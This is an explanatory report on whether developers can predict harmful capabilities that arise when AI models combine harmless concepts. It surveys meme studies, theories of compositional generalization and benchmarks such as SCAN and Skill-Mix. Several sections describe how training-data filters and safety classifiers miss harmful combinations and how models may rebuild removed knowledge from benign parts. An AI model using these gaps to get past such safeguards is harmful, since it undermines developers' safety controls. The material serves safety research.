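# Predicting harmful AI capabilities that arise from combining harmless training concepts

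## What it means for harmless concepts to combine into harm

Generative AI models can produce text and images that combine concepts in ways that never occurred in their training data. Most of these combinations are harmless, and many are the reason people use the models. A few cause harm even though their parts are harmless. For example, a neutral portrait and a neutral caption are each harmless, but the caption can demean the person when it is printed under the portrait. Researchers ask whether developers can predict such harms before a model produces them. This matters because removing harmful material from training data, a common safety measure, addresses the individual parts rather than their combinations.

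Internet memes are the best-studied relative of the portrait and its caption. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a collection of 10,000 memes for testing automatic detectors of hate speech. Their mild example is a compliment on how someone smells, laid over a photograph of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the words a compliment again, and changing the words to a remark about the smell of skunks makes the meme a plain statement about an animal. They call a minimal replacement of this kind a benign confounder, and it can also be used to test where the harm lies. If changing only the picture removes the hatred, and changing only the words also removes it, neither part was hateful by itself. If no change of wording removes it, the picture was hateful by itself. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that a caption that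 merely describes the picture makes most of the hateful memes in the collection benign.

### Concepts, composition and capability

In this report, a concept is a property, object, fact or skill that a model can learn from its training data. Composition means combining two or more learned concepts in one output or one line of reasoning. Suppose a model has seen many giraffes and many ice rinks, but never together, and can still draw a convincing giraffe on an ice rink. This is compositional generalization, which means successfully combining known concepts in ways that did not appear in the training data. Developers want this ability because no training set contains everything that users will ask for. The same ability makes compositional harm possible, which is harm that arises from combining concepts that are harmless on their own.

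*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) formally defines compositional harm for image generators. Let F be a safety judgement that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, let v₁ and v₂ be two concepts, and let G be the generator. Compositional harm occurs when F(v₁) = 1 and F(v₂) = 1 but F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0, where ⊕ stands for bringing the two concepts together in one picture. The definition also requires the picture to show both concepts, because counting a failure to draw one of them as safe behaviour would make weak models look safer than they are.

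The function F is an idealisation, because people disagree about what demeans whom. The trained annotators who rated memes for Kiela and colleagues reached an agreement score of 68.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is full agreement. Any forecast of harm is subject to the same uncertainty, however well the forecaster understands the model.

A capability is something a model can do under some input, whether or not it normally does it. A model trained to refuse certain requests may still be capable of fulfilling them. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that restricting what a model can do should be a goal separate from aligning it with human values, and they distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, while data filtering aims to remove them by excluding chosen material from the training data.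 To tell suppression from removal, developers need capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that current tests often miss capabilities that a little further training brings back.

### How the models learn

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. The model trained in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) has two components. A text encoder, trained beforehand and kept frozen, turns each caption into numbers. Removing pictures from the new training data therefore does not change what the encoder knows about words. An image generator learns to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits those numbers. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its broad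 knowledge. In later stages, together called post-training, developers adjust its behaviour with chosen examples and with feedback on its answers. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training on a smaller dataset. Developers can filter the data at any of these stages. Training either kind of model means adjusting numerical weights until the errors shrink, and nothing in that procedure specifies which concepts the model may combine.

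Researchers often cannot test the combination that worries them. Friedrich and colleagues state that they could not legally train or evaluate a model on illegal images, and they warn against reading their measurements as evidence about such material. Researchers usually test a harmless stand-in, or proxy, such as an odd pairing of an animal and a setting. A result from a proxy carries over only if the model combines the harmful concepts in the same way as the harmless ones, and researchers need separate evidence for that assumption. It might fail if, for instance, the model saw far fewer examples of one than of the other, or if post-training targeted only the harmful case.

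### Attributes, facts and skills

Composition takes several forms, and evidence about one does not automatically hold for the others.

Two attributes can appear together in one picture, as the giraffe and the ice rink do, and any harm usually depends on how people interpret the picture. Researchers find this form of combination the easiest to study because they can list the attributes, leave some pairs out of training, and look at what the model draws. Most work on image generators concerns this form, including the benchmarks of image composition, the work on models trained on filtered pictures, and the concept-graph experiment, which follows a small image model through training to see when it first draws pairs it has never been shown.

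A language model can also combine separate facts to infer a new one. It may learn from one document that a firm has its head office in a particular town, and from another which country the town is in. Asked for the firm's country, it can then give an answer that no document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when the facts come from training alone and the prompt contains none of them. Experiments on what language models infer from their training data deal with this form, which is a main worry for anyone who removes dangerous text in the hope of removing the knowledge too. The danger here is that a user could act on the conclusion, so the harm depends less on how an audience interprets it.

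Finally, a model can use skills in sequence. For example, it can read a table, convert the units and draft a plan from the result. Theories of how language models acquire skills are relevant to this form of combination, as are benchmarks that require several skills in one answer and capability evaluations of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The intermediate steps may all look routine to an observer who does not know what they will produce.

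For facts and skills, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild harmful knowledge that developers have removed, using benign facts or reasoning steps that they left intact. They raise this as a possibility in a position paper, and experiments are needed to determine how often it happens and with what kinds of knowledge.

### What "can it be predicted?" asks

Predicting harmful combinations involves at least three separate questions. The first is whether a given model will be capable of a combination that someone has already named. The second is when in training, or at what scale of model and data, that combination will appear, which would help developers decide when to test for it. The third is which combinations that nobody has named will prove harmful.

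The portrait and its caption show that knowing what a model can produce is different from knowing which outputs are harmful. A developer may be quite sure that an image generator can print any short sentence under any face, and may even know when in training the lettering became legible, but neither fact helps identify the sentences that would demean the person shown. Conversely, forum moderators can know about a hateful pairing for years before any model can draw it.

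Reach and timing are facts about a model that a good enough theory or a careful enough experiment could in principle settle, but discovery also requires facts about people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that the meaning of a combination in pictures depends on social and cultural contexts that keep changing, which leaves the resulting risks "difficult to enumerate in advance". A caption that is innocent today may become a taunt after next month's news, even if the model doesn't change. The danger of combined facts depends less on culture, but somebody still has to recognise that a particular conclusion is dangerous, and if no document states that conclusion, there may be no written warning about it.

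Progress on reach can make discovery more urgent. If a model can combine almost any two concepts, its limitations no longer protect anyone, and preventing harm depends on knowing which combinations to worry about.

### Why developers cannot simply list the combinations

Checking every combination of concepts is impractical because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. A set of n concepts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so even 1,000 concepts give 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Ten times as many concepts give about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many triples.

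Kiela and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme, including constructing it. At that pace, one person would need more than a hundred working years to cover the 499,500 pairs. The lists researchers have compiled are accordingly short, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues ended up with 51 pairs that their experts accepted. A pair of concepts also doesn't determine what a picture means, because the same two things can be related in an innocent way or an ugly one. A complete list would have to include the relations too.

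An automatic judge can easily process half a million pairs, so the harder problem is judging them accurately. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 8,187 pairs of a picture and a text. Human annotators rated the picture alone, the text alone and the two together, each as safe, borderline or unsafe. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 17 occurred; a clearly unsafe text, for example, never yielded a safe pair. When picture, text and pair were all unsafe, the models reached about 90% accuracy. When picture and text were each safe and only the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, while random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. In 34% of the wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had rated both parts correctly. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures date quickly. But they show that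 a model that judges the parts well may still judge combinations badly, and an automatic search for unnamed harms depends on judging combinations well.

### What a filter misses when it judges each item alone

The same patterns explain why a filter cannot work from ratings of the parts alone. A safe picture and a safe text sometimes make a safe pair and sometimes an unsafe one. A rule that receives only the two ratings must return the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Matched examples show this most clearly, such as those in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), where a small change to the picture or the prompt reverses the verdict on the whole.

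Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, worked out how well a rule can identify unsafe requests about a photograph if it uses only the picture or only the words. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmful if the food has spoiled but harmless if it is fresh, and asking for a description of the spoiled dish is also harmless. They built 600 groups of four cases by combining a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture gives the hazardous scene the same score under both requests, so the unsafe case ties with a safe one and the rule can rank it first in at most half of the groups. A rule that uses only the words produces a similar tie between the two scenes.

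A more common measure of detectors is the probability that an unsafe case outranks a safe one, with a tie counting as half. The picture-only rule can still score (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or about 0.83, on this measure, because the unsafe case outranks two of the three safe cases and ties with the other. So a filter that reads only one part may score well on average yet do no better than chance on the comparison that matters, between the unsafe case and the safe case that shares that part.

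Reading both the picture and the text helps a good deal. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues attached simple classifiers to the internal states of two models, and these ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% and 93.0% of the groups. The figures were still 93.0% and 85.9% when the models processed picture and text separately and the classifier received the two results side by side. The relation is thus not especially hard to detect for a system that receives both parts and has been trained on labelled examples of the same kind. It is less clear whether such a detector would recognise new kinds of combinations. Their test of transfer between two public benchmarks used classifiers that read only the picture, and those scored between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

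Filters for training data face a harder version of the problem, because the parts of a harmful combination may be in different items. The filter of Friedrich and colleagues is a function A that takes an image x and returns 1 if the image is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The filtered dataset keeps every image for which A(x) = 0, along with its caption, which the function never checks. A better filter could check captions too, and would then catch a demeaning caption paired with a portrait. But if the portrait is in one item and the wording of the caption is in another, even a perfect filter that checks each item separately would keep both, and the model could later combine them.

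Comparing items two at a time would not make the method work. Their collection of 7.94 million images contains about 31.5 trillion pairs, and a model builds its concepts from thousands of items at once. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that control through data depends on identifying nearly all the examples that give rise to a capability. For compositional harm, those examples are ordinary portraits and sentences. To prevent the combination by filtering alone, a developer would have to keep one of the two out of the training data entirely, and the model would lose every harmless use of it as well.

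## Theories of when learned concepts combine

A filter can remove every example of a combination from the training data and still leave its parts, so developers need to know when a model will combine the parts by itself. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a version of this question in 1988, when they observed that anyone who understands the sentence "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that a mind that can handle some combinations of parts can also handle the others. They argued that minds are systematic because they manipulate symbols by rules, and that a neural network, which computes with lists of numbers, could be systematic only by implementing a symbol system internally. Their opponents held that networks made symbols unnecessary. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial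 Neural Networks*, defend a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems.

Forecasting would be simple if models were fully systematic and could produce any combination of the concepts they had learned, or if they only memorised and could produce no combinations beyond those in their data. Real models fall somewhere in between, and theorists have tried to identify the properties of a model and its data that determine which new combinations it can produce.

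### Coverage in a grid of colours and shapes

Most of these theories depend on coverage, which is how well the training data represent the concepts and their combinations. Suppose a model has to learn a shop's tile prices from examples. The tiles come in five colours and five shapes, and each price is a charge for the colour plus a charge for the shape. The tiles form a grid of 25 cells, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape.

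If the purple triangle is the only combination missing from the examples, the model can work out its price. If a red circle costs 5, a purple circle 7 and a red triangle 9, then going from red to purple adds 2, so the purple triangle costs 11. The model needs only nine of the other 24 prices to work out the whole grid, those of the five circles and the five red tiles (the red circle is in both groups). If the entire purple row is missing, however, the examples lack the concept of purple itself, so the model can't work out what purple adds to the price or what a purple triangle costs.

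Examples that include every colour and every shape may still not determine every price. Suppose the examples are the 13 tiles that pair red or blue with a circle or square, or green, yellow or purple with a triangle, star or heart. If the charges for green, yellow and purple were 1 higher and those for triangles, stars and hearts 1 lower, all 13 prices would stay the same, but a red triangle would cost 1 less, so the examples don't determine its price. Adding one tile that pairs a colour from one group with a shape from the other, such as a red star, settles the 11 prices that are still missing.

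*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses this arithmetic to prove that a type of image classifier can handle any new combination in the "discrete affine hull" of its training combinations. In the tile example, the hull contains every cell whose price can be worked out by adding and subtracting known prices. The hull grows quickly towards the full grid as training combinations are added. The method requires training images with labelled attributes.

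Addition also has a limit. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes it for kernel models, which compute the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. For a pair of concepts z₁ and z₂ that occurs in training, the output has the form f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂), where the last term is specific to that pair. For an unseen pair, the last term is absent, so the model can only add f₁(z₁) and f₂(z₂). If the shop discounted only purple triangles, the model could not predict the discount from the other tiles.

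### When coverage guarantees success

Pictures are more complicated than prices because one object can hide another. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a guarantee that allows for this. They describe a picture as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where z_k lists the properties of object k, φ_k draws that object, and C assembles the separate drawings. The theorem concerns a model f̂ that uses the same C as the true process but must learn to draw the objects. It assumes that the functions are differentiable and that the model draws the objects correctly in at least one starting case. It also sets two conditions on coverage. Every object that appears in the test must appear somewhere in training, which rules out missing rows, and the training pictures must vary each object's companions enough to reveal all of it. If f̂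 then matches f on the training distribution P, it also matches f on the test distribution Q, including combinations that P lacks.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with pictures of two simple shapes on a black background. In training, they held one shape at a base setting while the other varied. They scored networks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always producing the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations. Across all combinations, it scored −0.500, while a network with the assembly step built in scored 0.951. When the researchers left a range of positions for one shape out of training, the second network failed at exactly those positions.

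A developer who knew C and could measure coverage could therefore predict that certain combinations will work. Predicting that a combination will fail is harder, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one variant that broke the visibility condition, the network still scored 0.979 across all combinations. A violated condition is therefore not enough to show that a model can't combine harmless concepts into a harmful capability.

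Although the ordinary network failed, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scale leads to compositional generalization* that models can succeed without built-in machinery for composition, given enough neurons and enough variety in the data. They built artificial tasks by mixing modules, each a set of network weights, from a shared stock. They then trained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, on some of the mixtures and tested them on the rest. Performance on new mixtures improved with more training tasks and neurons, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on new mixtures, whether the task was specified in numbers, in words or through examples.

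Their theorem helps explain why a network of moderate size can be enough. For any error ε greater than 0, a multilayer perceptron with on the order of M/ε² neurons, where M is the number of modules, can perform every task in the family to within ε. Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 doubles this bound but raises the number of possible three-module selections from 560 to 4,960, so a network that memorised each selection would have to grow much faster. The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, and the evidence that training will find it is experimental.

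Scale did not make up for poor coverage. Performance fell when a module was missing from all training tasks or when one group of modules never appeared with the rest, as with the two separate groups of tiles. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common. Because rarity matters as well as complete absence, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a measure of coverage that ranges continuously from even sampling to extreme gaps.

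The combinations in the training data also matter. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robot controllers trained on small datasets did poorly on new sequences of subtasks, although they had seen every subtask in training. The number of different subtask pairs in the training sequences helped explain success beyond what dataset size explained. Making a concept rarer in the training data may therefore weaken a model's ability to combine it with others, but none of this work gives a threshold below which a large model loses that ability.

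### Borrowing from similar combinations

A model may also combine two concepts it has never seen together if it has seen one of them combined with something similar to the other. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. Someone who has never seen this can picture it after seeing a chicken eat rice, because both birds have beaks and the interaction between beak and rice carries over. They know the peacock's colourful tail from other pictures of peacocks.

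Their theory arranges concepts in levels. The words of a caption set high-level concepts such as "peacock", these produce lower-level ones such as "beak", and the lowest level produces the image. The parents of a feature z, written Pa(z), are the higher-level features that directly influence it. A new combination d is within the model's reach if, for every feature z, some training combination d̃ satisfies

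supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d̃),

where supp stands for the range of values that the parents can take. In words, each piece of the new picture must have had the inputs it needs in some training picture, and different pieces may rely on different training pictures. The condition is easier to meet when each feature has few parents, so Kong and colleagues expect models with sparse connections between concepts to combine them better.

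In the peacock example, deleting every picture of a peacock with rice would not prevent the combination if the chicken pictures stayed in the training data. If all peacock pictures were deleted, the model would have no source for the tail. Kong and colleagues describe the transfer as possible "if and only if" the model has learned the shared interaction, but their theorem establishes only the "if", so it can't be used to show that a combination is impossible.

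A second theorem gives conditions under which a learner can recover the hidden features and their connections from images and captions. Among other things, the image must preserve all the information in the features, and features on the same level must not influence one another directly. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption may be restrictive and that the hidden graph is hard to check on real data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a similar requirement for reasoning in language models, where generalization depends on whether training recovers the underlying modules.

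### Skills that improve with scale

The skills involved in understanding text are hard to list, and Arora and Goyal (2023) avoid listing them in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that some set of skills exists, that each piece of text requires k of them drawn at random, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the text. They also assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, which is the part of its error in predicting words that a perfect predictor would avoid. They use scaling laws from earlier experiments, in which excess loss shrinks predictably as models and datasets grow, roughly halving when both become ten times larger.

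A low average error does not by itself show that a model has most skills, since the mistakes might cluster on texts that need certain ones. Arora and Goyal limit this clustering with a result from the theory of random graphs. Let θ be the fraction of texts on which the model makes mistakes. At least a fraction 1 − α of skills then have an error rate of at most βθ, for any β greater than 1 with αβ below 1, provided that

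H(θ) < kθ · D(βα ‖ α).

Here H(θ), the entropy, reflects how many ways the mistakes can be spread over the texts. D, a measure of the distance between two probabilities, reflects how unlikely it is that so many mistakes would fall on so few skills if each text's skills were drawn at random. In one illustration, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" extends its guarantee from single skills to combinations by joining k′ texts into one longer text. The longer text is about k′ times as likely to contain a mistake. If scaling cuts the model's loss from δ to δ/k′, the two effects cancel, and the larger model has the same guarantee for groups of k′ skills as the smaller model had for single skills. After a tenfold increase in scale, the model should therefore handle pairs of skills about as well as it used to handle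 single skills, and after another tenfold increase, groups of four. Ten thousand skills form about 416 trillion groups of four, far more than any training text could contain, so competence on even a tenth of them would mean that the model succeeds at combinations it has never seen.

A developer could use the result to estimate how much scaling a model would need to reach a given standard on combinations of a given size. It offers little help with a particular combination, because the guarantee covers only a fraction of the groups and may not include the worrying one. It also applies poorly to filtered data, because the proof assumes that skills combine at random and that the test text is of the same kind as the training text, whereas a filter deliberately removes some combinations. Arora and Goyal add that their theory cannot predict how fast a model improves within one field, such as finance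 or science, where the loss may fall at a different rate.

### Gradual, sudden and failed combination

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) makes the most precise predictions about when learned concepts combine, though for very simple networks. The setting resembles a street map, where each place a has a position x_a and each relation r is a displacement. If b lies in relation r to a, then x_a + r should equal x_b. If r_x is one block east, r_y is one block north and r_z is the diagonal that combines them, then r_z = r_x + r_y. Rydel trains the network on some of the facts, without giving it this law, and tests whether it can complete diagonals withheld from training.

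Rydel first asks whether the facts determine the law at all, meaning that every map consistent with them obeys it. If they do, the error in law j after t rounds of training, in a network with a single layer, is

δ_j(t) = Σ_k a_jk ζ_k(0) e^(−λ_k t/τ).

The sum runs over independent directions in which the map can be wrong. ζ_k(0) is the initial error in direction k, a_jk is how much law j depends on that direction, λ_k is how strongly the facts constrain it, and τ sets the time scale. Errors shrink faster in directions that the facts constrain more strongly. Where λ_k is zero, the facts do not constrain the direction, and in a single-layer network that error never shrinks.

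These cases produce different learning curves. In single-layer networks that learned 16 laws at once, the median time to master a law ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 rounds, depending on the evidence for it. Rydel predicted these times from the facts and the initial weights, without fitting anything to the observed curves. For networks of one to three layers, at least 98.8% of the predictions were within one 25-round test interval of the observed time.

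When the facts left a law undetermined, more training on the same facts hardly helped, but adding one linking fact did. Two thousand rounds later, networks with one, two and three layers completed 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the withheld diagonals, compared with 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6% for identical networks that had not received the fact. In another experiment, networks that had learned two separate maps could make at most one of 80 untaught comparisons between them. After one fact connecting the maps was added, the networks could eventually make nearly all 80. These comparisons became available together, but only after the networks had spent thousands of rounds learning the link. Redhardt and colleagues point to a different source of sudden jumps in earlier work on image generators, where success at a combination depends multiplicatively on success at its parts.

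If language models behaved in the same way, a filter that missed one linking document could leave the model able to make many inferences, and tests run before the model saw that document would be falsely reassuring. But Rydel's experiments used only linear networks in artificial worlds where every law is a sum, and Rydel leaves open whether the predictions hold for nonlinear networks or less regular relations. Even when the facts don't determine a law, a model may still get the answer right, because training may happen to settle on the correct solution among those that fit the facts.

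### Separate parts without new combinations

A network that stores each concept separately might be able to recombine them, so a developer might look inside the model instead of at its training data. McCoy and colleagues found good evidence of separate storage. They replaced networks' internal representations with the output of a formula that pairs each word or symbol with its position and adds up the pairs, and the networks' behaviour barely changed. They could also edit one part of a representation at a time. After they edited its representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a network behaved as if it had read that the doctor helped the clever lawyer. Across 31 kinds of edits in the language model GPT-OSS, the average accuracy was 0.903.

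Yet models that store concepts separately have often failed to generalize to new combinations. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Kim and Linzen trained networks to turn sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) and *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) both build on earlier findings that image models can separate factors such as shape and colour very well and still fail on new combinations, especially where the factors interact.

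McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for the combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that gives each word a list of numbers, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" roughly equals "queen". But word2vec works as a lookup table, so if "queen" never appeared in training, its entry would never acquire the right numbers, however orderly the rest of the table was. McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possible cause in other networks. The networks in which they found the structure are also mostly different from the ones that failed in earlier studies, so the contrast is partly between kinds of models. They tested their formula on pairings of word and position that they had left out when fitting it, but they had not withheld those pairings from the networks' training.

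Redhardt and colleagues found, within a single type of network, that a model can receive a task's modules separately and still fail to combine them. They gave some networks a description of each task that listed its modules as separate numbers, and the networks that failed on new mixtures had lost this information in their deeper layers. They also proved that if a model is right on new combinations with probability above 1 − δ, and the tasks differ enough from one another, then some decoder can recover the modules from the description the model received with probability at least 1 − √δ. For δ = 0.01, that is 90%. However, recoverable modules do not guarantee generalization. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise states a requirement for success, not a guarantee.

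Failing to find a concept inside a model is therefore more informative than finding it. Redhardt and colleagues compared how easily they could decode the requested concepts from four image generators with how often the generators drew them correctly, across many kinds of scenes. Ease of decoding accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success. A developer who can't find a concept has some reason to expect trouble with its combinations, but still has to test whether the model combines the concepts even after finding them all.

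### From theorem to forecast

To apply these theorems to a real model, someone must first divide its training data into a grid of concepts. Whether a gap in the data counts as a missing cell or a missing row depends on how they divide it. If a dataset contains violet and mauve tiles but none labelled purple, one analyst will see a missing row and another will see a colour that the model can infer from its neighbours. Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks for this reason. They note that the process behind real data is mostly unknown, and that it remains an open question which real training distributions support generalization. Wiedemer and colleagues likewise point out that the composition function C is unknown for language and that a model would have to learn it.

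In all of these theories, more specific predictions require more knowledge. Predictions about a particular combination require knowing the concepts, how they interact and which combinations occur in training. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't require this knowledge, but without it the theory can only make predictions about combinations in general. Neither approach gives a firm forecast to a developer worried about one specific pair.

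The theorems also don't account for harm. They define success as matching the true output, so a model that correctly draws a demeaning combination succeeds as much as one that correctly draws a giraffe on an ice rink. Adding a safety judgement would bring back the problem of the discount on purple triangles. For example, the earlier photograph of fresh or spoiled food could come with a request to describe the food or to serve it. If each safe case scores 0 and the only examples are the three safe cases, an additive rule predicts 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for serving the spoiled food, which classifies it as safe. The harm comes entirely from the term specific to that pair, and the other three cases contain no information about it.

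## Benchmarks of combining known concepts and skills

Theory rarely settles whether a model can produce one specific combination, so researchers also test models directly with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To build a benchmark for compositional generalization, they choose some concepts, train a model on examples that include all of them, and hold out certain combinations for the test. They also check that the model has mastered each concept separately, because a model that can't draw a giraffe will fail to draw one on an ice rink whether or not it can combine concepts. If the model succeeds, that is evidence of compositional generalization only if the training data contained no giraffes on ice rinks. Researchers can be sure of that when they choose the training data themselves, so the cleanest benchmarks use artificial tasks.

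### SCAN

The best-known early example is SCAN, a small artificial language of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

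Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. A network trained on 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the others. Scores fell sharply when the held-out commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one test, the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands between 24 and 48, and the best score was 20.8%. In another, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of longer command. The best network then translated 1.2% of the longer commands that contained "jump".

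The networks scored 90.3% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training data, which never included the phrase "turn left" in a longer command but often required the action, because "walk left" also begins with a left turn. Similarly, a filter that searches for a phrase could leave the underlying concept in the training data.

The networks also got better at handling "jump" gradually as Lake and Baroni added examples. After training on eight different longer commands with "jump", the best network correctly translated 38.3% of the rest. With 16 it translated 77.8%, and with 32, 88.4%.

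*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that very simple models can do well on SCAN without compositional generalization, so a good score is weaker evidence of that ability than it may seem. The paper proposes a harder companion benchmark called NACS. Later models solved the tests that the recurrent networks had failed.

One solution was to train a network specifically for combination. In 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* described a network trained on many versions of the task, each with the word meanings reshuffled, so that it had to work out how to use each word from a few examples. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network after ordinary training. But it got every command wrong on the test with longer action sequences, which shows that a model can do well at one kind of combination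 and still fail at another, even within a language of 13 words.

The other solution changed only the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested a large language model on the longer commands without training it on SCAN. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model translated 16.7% of the commands correctly. When the prompt also led it to break each command into shorter ones and translate those first, it translated 99.7% correctly. Researchers call such efforts to bring out an ability elicitation. Anyone relying on the first score would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the capability. SCAN had been public for years by then, so the pretraining data may have included it, but the score of 16.7% suggests that memorization alone was not enough.

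### Vision models and the distance from the training data

The SCAN results depend heavily on how different the test commands are from the training commands. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for pictures by training more than 5,000 vision models. The models had to name the attributes of a pictured object, such as its size, shape and colour, and an answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right.

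The framework controls difficulty with a number c, the minimum number of attributes that a test picture shares with the most similar training picture. If the test picture shows a small blue cube, c = 3 means that the training data also contain small blue cubes. With c = 2, the training data contain a picture that matches two of the three attributes, such as a small blue ball. With c = 1, the closest training picture may match only one, as a small red ball does. With c = 0, an attribute value may be missing from the training data, like the purple row in the grid of tiles. Earlier benchmarks had different, unstated values of c, which made their scores hard to compare.

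Camposampiero and colleagues used six datasets, ranging from simple computer-drawn shapes to photographs of real objects, and excluded about 60% of the pairs of attribute values from training. No model handled missing attribute values on any dataset, while almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two datasets of simple shapes, most models scored close to 100% when c was at least 2 but did poorly when c was 1.

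ResNet-18, a standard network, named every attribute correctly in only 11.3% to 41.6% of the held-out pictures on four of the datasets. Camposampiero and colleagues trace such failures to entanglement, in which a network stores two attributes as one joint feature. A network that has learned "small cube" as a single feature can recognise small cubes of a new colour, but that feature does not help it recognise a large cube.

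To test the explanation, they built a version with a separate network for each attribute. It scored between 46.7% and 76.1% on the same four datasets but had several times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A smaller version, which separated only the first layer, added at most 16% more parameters and scored between 43.9% and 66.2%. Separation clearly helps, but even the version with completely separate networks made many errors.

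More training did not remove the problem. Models pretrained on a large collection of photographs generally did worse than models trained from scratch, and up to 240 times as many training steps brought no similar improvement. Redhardt and colleagues found that scale helps, but they increased the number of neurons and the variety of training tasks. Extra steps on the same pictures add no variety. The models that failed were also small by current standards, and the method requires labels for every relevant attribute. Their failures are therefore poor evidence that a large image generator would fail to draw a new combination.

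### Random combinations of language skills

Language skills are harder to label than colours and shapes, so *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses 101 skills that have an entry or listing in Wikipedia, which any large language model should have encountered. The test picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a short text on that topic that uses all the skills. For example, a model may have to write at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Because the combinations are random and there are very many of them, a developer can't easily prepare a model for each one.

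GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks for 94% of the combinations of two skills. This fell to 68% for three skills, 52% for four, 36% for five and 29% for six. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a large open model of the time, scored 28% for two skills and 2% for three. These figures count the best of three attempts, and GPT-4 did the grading. When LLaMA-2 graded instead, it gave higher marks overall and favoured models from its own family. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The steady fall as skills are added is still a useful check on Arora and Goyal's theory, which predicts that larger models can combine more skills.

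A low score might mean that a model lacks some of the skills or that it can't combine them. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations by fine-tuning smaller models on texts written by GPT-4. The study divided the skills into 53 literary and rhetorical ones and 48 others, including logic and common sense. The training texts included examples of every skill by itself, but combined only the literary and rhetorical ones.

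Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat succeeded at 4% of the combinations of three skills from the other group. Training on single skills raised its success with one skill from 46% to 87%, but its success with three rose only to 5%. When the training also included pairs of literary and rhetorical skills, success with three skills from the other group rose to 25%, and adding triples raised it to 37%. Another small model, Mistral-7B, went from 8% to 49%. Gains on larger combinations were modest. LLaMA-2 reached 9% with four skills and 2% with five.

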